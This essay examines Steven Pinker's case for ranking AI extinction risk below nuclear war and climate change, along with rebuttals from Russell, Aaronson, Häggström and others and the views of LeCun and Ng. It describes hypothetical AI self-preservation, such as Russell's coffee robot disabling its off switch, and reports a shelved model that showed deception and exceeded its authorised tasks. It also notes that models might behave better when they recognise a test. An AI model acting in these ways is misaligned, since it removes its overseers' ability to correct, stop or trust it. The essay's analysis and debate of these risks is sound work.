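# Steven Pinker and Others Who Rank AI Below Nuclear War and Climate Change

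## What Pinker argued in Enlightenment Now

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist and popular science writer. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that human life has improved by almost every measure since the 18th century, mostly because of reason and science. One chapter, "Existential Threats", addresses the objection that a single great disaster could undo this progress. Pinker answers that nuclear war and climate change are real and unsolved dangers, while the fear that artificial intelligence will annihilate humanity resembles the panic over the Y2K computer bug. Some prominent AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, also reject warnings of extinction by AI, partly for other reasons. Others in the field, such as Stuart Russell, think Pinker has misunderstood the danger.

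To support his optimism, Pinker reports in *The Future of Progress*, the chapter after the one on threats, that world life expectancy has risen from 30 to 71 years and that extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90 percent of humanity to less than 10. He doesn't claim that such trends must continue, only that many of them probably will. On this view, people who predict doom have to explain why so many earlier predictions failed.

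### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. The philosopher Émile Torres used nearly the same definition in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without ending it, for instance a tenth, which today would be roughly 800 million people.

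Whether nuclear war outranks AI depends a good deal on whether the risk in question is catastrophe or extinction. The nuclear analyst James Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, writes that a nuclear war could be far worse than any cataclysm in recorded history, but leaves open whether it threatens human existence. One commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees with the title, even allowing for nuclear winter (the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities might cause), but adds that a shattered civilisation might be more vulnerable to later disasters. A person could therefore consistently believe that nuclear war is more likely than AI to kill a billion people, but less likely to kill everyone.

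Pinker mostly asks whether a threat is real and what people can do about it. He doesn't rank the threats separately on the two scales. He has called existential risk a "useless category", and his chapter covers threats from hackers to exploding stars.

### Sorting the threats

In an essay adapted from the chapter for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, Pinker sorts the threats into three groups. Some, including annihilation by AI, are imaginary, "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". Others had some basis, but people are already reducing them. Overpopulation has not brought mass starvation, because farming improved and people who escape poverty and illiteracy choose to have fewer children. Resources have not run out, because scarcity raises prices, which leads people to conserve, dig deeper or find substitutes. Pinker calls the third group, climate change and nuclear war, real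 and "nowhere near being solved".

Pinker's sorting of threats has held up less well for disease, since Covid-19 arrived two years after the book. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Enlightenment Now*, he was also fairly relaxed about disease, reasoning that health workers usually stop outbreaks such as Ebola before they become pandemics.

Pinker uses Y2K as his model of an imaginary threat. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 a program might read the year as 1900 and fail. Experts and politicians warned that bank balances would vanish, aircraft would fall and missiles would launch, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker, a former programmer, was in New Zealand at midnight and saw nothing happen. The people who had done the repairs took the credit, but Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses had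 made no preparations and had no problems either. This is his best evidence, because those countries and businesses are the closest thing to a control group.

His source for the episode is less one-sided. Torres checked it for *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* and found a short *New York Times* article with a documentary video. According to the article, much was overblown, but "there were also legitimate concerns". According to the video, the US Senate's final report found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent.

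So Y2K looks like a real defect with wildly exaggerated consequences rather than a delusion. It is also an odd comparison for AI. Programmers knew exactly what the bug was and when it would strike, to the minute, and they could fix it with tedious work. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a machine more capable than its makers. Pinker concludes only that people are vulnerable to "techno-apocalyptic delusions", not that every warning is one, so he needs arguments about AI itself to put it in the same group.

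### The two arguments against AI doom

Pinker makes two arguments, one about an AI that wants power and the other about an AI that destroys people by accident. Outside the book, he states them most fully in a second adaptation, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*.

Pinker argues that fear of a power-hungry AI confuses intelligence with dominance. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, natural selection bundled reasoning with urges to dominate rivals and amass resources, because evolution is a competition. Engineers who design an intelligence don't need to include those urges. He remarks that jet planes have surpassed eagles at flying, and nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle. He had made the same case in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), where he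 noted that many technological prophets don't consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wishing to dominate anyone.

Pinker also doubts that superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, is a sensible idea. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to its own kind of problem. He argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, one domain at a time, and that a faster processor doesn't shorten the experiments. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which an AI that designs a better chip for itself must still wait for someone to build a factory to make it. Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and thought the concept "barely coherent".

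This part of Pinker's argument has aged worst. Torres cites a count of at least 45 AGI projects at the time, including one at Harvard. Pinker called the systems of the 2010s idiot savants, each nearly helpless outside its own task. That was fair enough in 2018, but it does not describe today's models, which write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject. Naam's point about factories has held up better, although it concerns how fast an AI could gain power, not whether it could.

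In the accident scenario, a version of the genie or King Midas story, an AI carries out its goal to the letter. Told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level, it floods a town. The best-known version is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they need the same characters to be both brilliant and stupid. The designers are gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine but give it control of the universe without testing it, and the machine can transmute elements and rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. He says that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends are what intelligence consists of, not extras that engineers might forget to install. Real engineers, he argues, build in small steps and test as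 they go. He quotes Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", only about building bridges.

In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praises the book warmly and shares its ranking. He thinks AI could be a threat, but that more prosaic dangers are much more imminent. However, he doesn't accept Pinker's reasons, because he thinks the two arguments conflict. If goals are separate from intelligence, then a very intelligent being can pursue a goal that looks insane to everybody else, as plenty of clever people have done.

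The objection is serious, because a swindler also understands what the victim wants. To rule out the accident, Pinker needs a machine that both understands human intentions and acts on them, but his argument about dominance denies that intelligence brings any particular motive with it. He can still reply that designers will supply the right goals and check the result, but then his argument depends almost entirely on engineering practice rather than on the supposed paradox. Aaronson is gloomy about engineering practice. He points out that people built nuclear weapons for what seemed excellent moral reasons at the time, and that copyable code would be harder to contain than bombs.

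Another gap is that Pinker's first argument rules out only an inborn lust for power, but an AI might also seek power as a means to other goals. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls explaining the difference between an AI's final and instrumental goals at a panel in Brussels in October 2017. By his account, Pinker then made the very mistake he had tried to prevent. The theory Häggström had in mind leads to instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an AI the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Such a machine would resist shutdown because it can't finish its job when it is off, even if it had no alpha-male psychology.

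### Do false alarms do harm?

Pinker thinks that the AI danger is improbable and that worrying about it does a lot of harm. The second claim turns the chapter's list of threats into a ranking.

Pinker argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. Fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. And the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because they want to keep that option against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterror and cyberattacks. These are serious examples, but the first two are false alarms about nuclear arms, a danger Pinker considers real. They show that panic about a real threat can do damage, but give no special reason to keep quiet about speculative threats. He also lists the ozone hole among the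 problems the world has dealt with, and that effort began with scientists raising an alarm. A forum essay, *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, makes the related complaint that Pinker offers no way to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of a catastrophe.

Pinker also argues that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower, and anxiety", and that adding exotic scenarios to the list of threats makes the real ones seem less urgent. People judge how probable something is by how easily they can picture it, so a vivid science-fiction plot may worry them as much as a real hazard.

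Researchers have tested a closely related claim, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Many critics of such talk make this claim, as did the journal *Nature* in an editorial to which *Big bang, low bar* is a reply. The Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it on 10,800 people in 2024 and published the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered experiments, one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. Three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a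 single newspaper style so that only their content would differ. All participants then rated what AI could cause, and in the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not distract people from present harms, whose rating also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points. The second study offered some support for Pinker, since people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop. Its participants still rated present harms as more likely than extinction, which fits poorly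 with the idea that people give a vivid scenario as much credence as a real one.

The experiments are only partial evidence against Pinker. They measured worry straight after people read a few headlines, and they compared only worries about AI, whereas Pinker's concern is that AI crowds out nuclear war and climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article reports results only for the AI questions. Anxiety is also just one of the three items in Pinker's budget. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a foundation that gives a million dollars to AI safety can't give the same million to arms control, however its staff feel about either.

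Pinker calls fatalism "the greatest danger of all" because people who think humanity is finished see no reason to give up fossil fuels. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey can't show whether pessimism led to this attitude or the reverse, and Torres, who came to the field through this kind of fear, asks for evidence that alarm paralyses more people than it moves to act. Evidence from campaigners gives Pinker some support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction by AI have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But the extinction messages may have failed because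 people were indifferent rather than despairing.

### Nuclear war and climate change, then and since

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker included "the prospect of a nuclear world war" among the things people "no longer have to worry about". Häggström quotes this line and calls it unfounded because the reasons for concern had never gone away. Pinker was a little more guarded in *The Real Risk Factors For War* (2013), where he wrote that war between great powers had essentially vanished but that those who expected another big one might be right. By 2018 he considered nuclear war one of the world's two most pressing problems.

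In the chapter, Pinker calls for governments to promise not to use nuclear weapons first and to take missiles off "launch on warning", the posture in which a country fires as soon as its sensors report an attack, before anyone can be sure the attack is real. He wants stable deterrence in the meantime and eventual abolition. According to SuperSummary, he thinks decades of grim predictions by physicists did little for disarmament and may have encouraged states to build more weapons as a deterrent. He is encouraged that the world's arsenals had shrunk by 85 percent, or some 54,000 weapons, since the 1980s.

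The risk of nuclear war can still be large with a smaller arsenal. Aaronson says that even a 0.5 percent chance each year would be far too high. Over 70 years, that adds up to about 30 percent.

Pinker follows mainstream climate science. He expects two to four degrees Celsius of warming if emissions go unchecked, and he recommends carbon pricing, nuclear power and other zero-carbon energy, and carbon capture. He calls himself "conditionally optimistic," meaning he thinks people can solve the problem if they work at it. He points to an encouraging 44 percent fall in the carbon dioxide the world emits per dollar of economic output. But warming depends on total emissions, which would stay the same if the economy grew by about 79 percent over the same period.

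Neither trend has gone as he hoped. In 2018 Pinker expected "more reductions to come" in nuclear stockpiles, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, wrote that nuclear arms expansion "is accelerating". China had about 500 warheads and planned to have 1,000 by 2030, according to Next Big Idea Club's *5 Chilling Realities That Bring Nuclear Threat Close to Home*, and thousands of weapons worldwide remained on hair-trigger alert. The change to launch procedures that Pinker wanted had not happened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Global emissions from fossil fuels dipped in the pandemic year of 2020 and then climbed to new records.

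All this suggests that Pinker was right to call the two dangers unsolved but too hopeful about how they would develop. Some specialists thought him too hopeful from the start. Eric Chivian (2018), who co-founded the physicians' group that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for its work against nuclear war, wrote that Pinker "knows almost nothing" about nuclear weapons and perhaps even less about environmental change. Chivian thought it was dangerous to scold people who sound the alarm, because nobody musters the will to prevent a danger they don't recognise.

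### The quarrel over quotations

The most detailed attack on the chapter was *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019), published in Salon when Torres was writing as Phil Torres. Torres accused Pinker of misusing quotations and attacking straw men. Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey, a political economist whom the book calls an engineer, told Torres that the words were accurate but "taken completely out of context", since he does fear an ecological apocalypse. Pinker had also quoted a line about humanity being "screwed" from a book review by Kai Bird. Bird was writing only about nuclear weapons, and told Torres he hadn't meant that Armageddon was inevitable.

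The more serious charge is that Pinker argues against straw men. He writes of a "Robopocalypse", but the researchers he has in mind worry about losing control of very capable software. He also frames the debate as optimists against pessimists, though many of those most afraid of extinction are technological utopians who fear it because they expect so much of the future.

Pinker replied within days, in an email that a biologist posted online with his permission. He wrote that the quotations were "apt sayings" and that he had never claimed the people he quoted agreed with him. Zencey had acknowledged to him that apocalyptic thinking is seductive, but had added that this doesn't make it wrong. Pinker complained that Torres had answered his arguments about AI only by citing the authority of people who shared Torres's opinion. He restated one of those arguments more sharply, writing that no one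 would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, just as no one builds any complex technology to serve one purpose regardless of the consequences. He gave the example of his food processor, which has a safety guard.

Pinker has the stronger case on the quotations, at least with Zencey, whose sentence means the same in the book as in the original. His complaint about authority is weaker, because he appeals to authority in the same email when he says that most AI researchers dismiss the existential threat. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 percent, which is low but still a serious risk.

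Torres's charge about Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss. The book lists Russell among the AI experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI poses an existential threat. Pinker defended the listing by pointing to an article in which Russell gives reasons for optimism about managing the risk. Russell had already told Torres that describing him this way was "an incorrect characterization".

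## The dispute between Pinker and Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the usual way of building AI, which his textbook taught, will become dangerous as machines grow more capable, so he is an awkward person to quote in support of Pinker's case.

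Pinker takes Russell's remark about building bridges to mean that safety is already part of engineering, so AI researchers will handle it too. Russell's other statements suggest he was describing what AI research should become. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the field had so far "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". Sophos News (2015) reported that Russell wanted students to learn to think about human values as fusion researchers think about containment. One of his slides for a talk hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, reads "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI".

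Pinker quoted Russell accurately but treated a goal as something already achieved. Civil engineers can take safety for granted because they know how to calculate loads, and Russell thinks AI researchers have no equivalent yet. When Pinker repeated the remark to him in 2020, Russell did not dispute the quotation but argued against the conclusion. In his email to Torres, he had objected to being listed among the sceptics.

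In an email published by Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Pinker accuses Russell of a "two-step" in which he first imagines an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then announces that we must have safeguards. The complaint is unfair because nobody knows what the safeguards are.

### The trouble with a fixed objective

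In the usual approach to AI, which Russell calls the "standard model", people give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. He pointed out in 2020 that control theory and statistics work the same way. An engineer minimises a cost function and a statistician minimises a loss function, but neither theory determines what the function should be.

Russell calls the danger the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, then found he couldn't eat. A machine that optimises a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, even for a tiny gain. In Pinker's example of the dam, suppose the machine's score depends only on how close the water is to the target level. Opening the gates fully brings the water within one centimetre of the target but floods a town, while opening them halfway brings it within two centimetres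 and floods nobody. The machine opens the gates fully, because flooding the town doesn't affect its score.

Pinker replied that nobody builds things to pursue a single goal. In *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, he noted that car designers don't aim only for speed, but also include brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Russell called the contrast between one goal and many "a complete red herring". He argued that however many goals a machine has, they add up to a single ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether people would rank those futures the same way. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He invited Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper so that others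 could look for flaws in it.

Russell is right about the logic, since adding goals makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. But Pinker's example of a car shows that an incomplete list is often good enough. A car has few ways to affect the things its designers forgot, so the omissions matter only when a machine can act in many more ways.

Pinker claims that the accident stories require a machine that is both brilliant and stupid. Russell answered a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks in his adaptation of the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this, but says its objective would give those problems no weight.

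### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's best-known example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and that there is a 10 percent chance somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves its off switch alone, and nearly 1 if it disables the switch first and doing so barely lowers its chance of delivering the coffee. A machine that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch.

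Russell's coffee-fetching robot doesn't need to fear death or want power to resist being switched off. He expects machines with very different objectives, such as curing cancer or calculating digits of pi, to resist too, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, which help with almost any task. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, is Russell's answer to Pinker's charge that people project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

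In 2020 Pinker called this argument fallacious. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself. He added that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused to work as its battery ran down.

The phone is a weak counterexample because it doesn't plan anything. The bee fits Russell's theory quite well, since he claims only that survival is useful as a means to something else. A coffee robot would also destroy itself if that were the best way to deliver the coffee. Pinker has a better point about customers, who do reject products that annoy them. That would weed out a lot of bad behaviour, provided it shows up while the machine is still easy to replace.

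The example also assumes that the robot knows about the switch and can do something about it. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell discussed a program that had taught itself to play Atari games but couldn't tamper with its own score because it could act only inside the game. He thought the problem would become serious once a machine could act in the real world, as software agents now do when they run commands on a company's computers.

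### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to build machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but aren't certain what those preferences are. The machines would learn them partly by watching people. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, he imagines a household robot that sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine and end up happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine works backwards from behaviour to the goal behind it.

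Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it assigns a 70 percent probability to its owner wanting coffee, which would be worth +10, and a 30 percent probability to coffee doing harm, worth −10, perhaps because a doctor has forbidden caffeine. If the robot disables its off switch and makes the coffee, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops it whenever the coffee would do harm, the expected value is 7. The last option is best because a person reaching for the switch has information the robot lacks. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell describes his work as building systems that are "happy to be turned off".

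The robot benefits less from leaving its off switch working as it becomes more certain of what its owner wants, and not at all if it is completely sure. A confident but mistaken robot would therefore still be a problem. The benefit also shrinks if the owner often presses the switch by mistake.

Russell himself told Pinker about another weakness in his proposal. People's preferences change, and a machine could satisfy them by changing what people want. Anything it does will affect their preferences somewhat, and he said nobody knows where to draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable influence. In his 2019 slides for the Future of Life Institute, Russell also wrote that real people are irrational and often nasty, and suggested giving no weight to preferences that come from sadism or envy. That is an ethical decision, which observing people's behaviour can't settle. Russell called his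 proposal a research agenda and said he was "not that optimistic" that the problem would be easy.

### What they said to each other in 2020

Pinker and Russell talked for nearly two hours, and for much of the first hour they agreed. Both thought that intelligence doesn't determine what a being wants, an idea they traced to the philosopher David Hume. Both also thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would soon reach its limits. Russell said that when people told him a thousandfold increase in scale would produce machines cleverer than humans, "I just smile". Pinker said that systems such as Siri had already reached those limits in some ways, because they couldn't properly parse a request for restaurants that are not McDonald's.

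Pinker and Russell both underestimated deep learning, but the mistake weakens Pinker's argument more, because he used the technology's limits to argue that superintelligence was a dubious idea, close to "magic". Russell had only guessed that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of the century, and he noted that this was later than most experts expected.

Pinker and Russell nearly agreed about the odds that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Russell said he didn't find it "particularly plausible". He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn how to make the machines safe or restrict further development. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunny weather tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it.

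Pinker repeated his worry that exotic threats would divert talent from real ones. If any disaster with a probability above zero deserves attention because the stakes are so high, he asked, should we also guard against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils"? Russell replied that we should certainly ask questions if somebody were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding them. This is a good answer because people are deliberately trying to build the AI he worries about, so the case for worrying doesn't have to rest on a minuscule probability multiplied by an enormous loss.

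They also drew opposite lessons from nuclear power. Pinker thinks exaggerated fear after Chernobyl deprived the world of a clean source of energy, while Russell thinks the industry lost those benefits because it had paid too little attention to the risks. Russell had already criticised Pinker in his article for relying on the "culture of safety in advanced societies". He argued that such a culture consists of people who point out how things might fail and then find ways to prevent it, and that "with AI, the standard model is the failure mode". He told Pinker that keeping quiet about the problem was more like the attitude of the party committee at Chernobyl.

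Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", but he thought the examples were too silly to count as engineering. He said no competent person would give a machine control of the world's infrastructure and tell it to maximise happiness, so there was no need to warn them against it. Russell said the examples were meant to rule out easy solutions. Somebody proposes an objective, somebody else finds a disastrous way to satisfy it, and the proposal fails.

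Pinker made his best argument near the end. Russell had said that nobody could test a superintelligence properly, because that would mean simulating the whole world and every way the machine might use it. Pinker answered that the same complexity would prevent the machine from becoming so powerful, because it couldn't predict the chaotic reactions of billions of people and would have to learn about the physical world through slow experiments. Russell agreed that perfect prediction was nonsense. But a machine could outmanoeuvre people without perfect foresight, just as chess programs beat every human player without calculating every possible game.

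Russell has since become more alarmed. By February 2026 he was accusing technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity, according to Bove's *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (2026).

### Do the builders test first?

Pinker's confidence rests largely on the premise that engineers test a system before giving it control over anything important. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would worry if the culture of engineering changed radically, but that he saw no sign of this. He also accepted that some engineers might be irresponsible and that the law should hold them to account.

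Russell doubts that testing is enough even when engineers do it. He reminded Pinker of Intel's Pentium chip, which passed billions of test calculations in the 1990s and still went on sale with a fault in division (Russell misremembered it as multiplication). A mathematical proof of the design would have caught the fault. He also recalled an exchange with Yann LeCun of Facebook, who had said that only an extremely stupid person would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which means choosing posts by how often people click on them. LeCun said Facebook had dropped it years ago because it was the incorrect objective.

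Testing did stop a release in 2026, when OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Pinker can fairly say that this is how engineering is supposed to work. But OpenAI presumably didn't intend to train a deceptive model, which supports Russell's view that good intentions and skilled engineers aren't enough to get the objective right. Testing also has a weakness with AI that it doesn't have with bridges, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave better until it ends.

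Russell would rather have mathematical proof. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, he described how engineers might prove that an air traffic control program will never let two planes collide. They write a cautious description of how planes can move, including limits on their acceleration, and prove that no collision can happen within those limits. The proof holds for real planes as long as they stay within the limits. Nobody can yet write such a description of everything a superintelligence might do, so proof is not yet an alternative to testing. A program that rewrites itself is harder still. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop running. If a machine could turn itself into any program, nobody could prove that it would stay safe. Russell didn't know how much this would matter in practice, since a real machine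 would build each new version from the old one and its experience.

Even a well-known fault can go uncorrected. In 2020 Russell borrowed an example from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compares the fossil fuel industry to a superintelligent machine with a badly designed objective. The industry pursues profit and ignores the damage to everybody else, and Russell said it had won even though people pointed out the risk a hundred years ago. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. Pinker probably explains climate change better, but his explanation doesn't help his case about AI. If people keep using a harmful technology because it is useful and the harm falls on others, a company might keep using an AI system that had failed its tests for the same reason.

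## LeCun, Ng and others who reject extinction warnings

Pinker trusts engineers to build safe machines but isn't an AI engineer himself, unlike Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who have both led AI research at very large companies. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and later founded AMI Labs. Ng helped start Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and invests in start-ups through his AI Fund.

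Both men profit from the growth of AI and would probably lose money if governments slowed it down. That doesn't make them wrong, but Ng's commercial motives are relevant because he accuses many people who warn of extinction of having their own.

### Ng, from Mars to the Senate

In 2015 Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on preventing overpopulation on Mars. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that the problem might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he didn't know how to work productively on anything so distant. He thought job losses were the bigger worry. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference the next year. He said he didn't object to people starting a committee to study killer robots, but he didn't want to be on it.

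Ng thought human-level AI was far off because the translation programs of 2015 had read almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. People still learn from far less text than machines do. But the transformer, an important new design for neural networks, appeared only two years later, and with enough data and computing power it made machines good translators. As another example of how quickly AI has improved, Bengio (2023) recalled in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten.

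Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious problem of job displacement.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, they included Hinton, Bengio and executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked. The statement put AI in the same class as nuclear war, which Pinker had refused to do, and didn't mention climate change.

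Ng replied on Twitter, "I don't get it". According to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*, he could see risks such as bias, job losses and concentration of power, but no way for AI to cause extinction. That December he gave his reasons to a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". His *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* calls the comparison with nuclear weapons "highly questionable", since AI helps people make better decisions while nuclear weapons blow up cities.

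### One chance in ten million

Ng complained that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen". He proposed to break the disaster into steps, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the results. For the next 100 years he gave these figures:

- The chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity is less than 0.1 percent.
- The chance that other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it is less than 1 percent.
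- The chance that the rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through access to nuclear weapons, is less than 1 percent.

The product, 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, is one in ten million. Ng added that at that rate, AI would wipe out humanity about once in a billion years.

The multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. That makes the second figure hard to defend. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw that turns one system against its makers might well affect the others. A system that could deceive its developers might also deceive other AI systems. If the three chances were 10, 50 and 10 percent, the result would be one in 200, or 50,000 times Ng's estimate. Those numbers have no better foundation than his, and he admitted that his assumptions were debatable. So the calculation can't show that the risk is tiny,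 although it does show where people disagree. Ng is right that anyone who announces a 10 percent chance of extinction should also list the steps.

He also wanted the government to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their odds, which many worried researchers would support. He suggested that drug companies making many new cures quickly and cheaply would be a warning sign for AI-assisted bioweapons, because they would probably learn to do this before terrorists with few resources could make dangerous organisms.

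Ng cited climate change as a problem that AI can help solve. He pointed to ClimaX, a Microsoft model for weather and climate, and said AI could greatly speed up the response to a pandemic. An estimate of AI's dangers should therefore subtract the dangers it reduces. This is a better argument than Pinker's about a limited budget of anxiety, because Ng identifies a specific harm from slowing AI down. But it mainly supports developing useful applications. A weather model doesn't need to be able to run a company or write its own successor, and a government could restrict the most autonomous systems without restricting weather models.

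Ng comes closest of these sceptics to Pinker's ranking. He calls climate change and pandemics "known risks", thinks the chance of extinction by AI is extremely small, and rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He has not argued in detail that nuclear war or climate change deserves more attention than AI.

### Why LeCun expects people to stay in control

LeCun's best-known argument is the one Pinker makes about dominance. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in *Scientific American* in 2019. Russell, Bengio and others debated the article with LeCun on Facebook. Russell answered with his example of a coffee-fetching robot, which needs no inborn drive to resist being switched off.

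LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought that only incompetent designers would leave out safeguards, or a way to add new ones when the machine misbehaved. His first answer works for small errands, but a machine that manages an investment fund never finishes its task. A machine pursuing one objective also has a reason to stop people from adding safeguards, since it would then achieve less of that objective. Designers would have to build the machine to accept corrections, which Russell is trying to do with machines that are unsure what people want.

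In June 2023, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Support for the motion fell from about 67 percent of the audience before the debate to about 64 percent afterwards, so LeCun and Mitchell won, since the winner is the side that gains votes.

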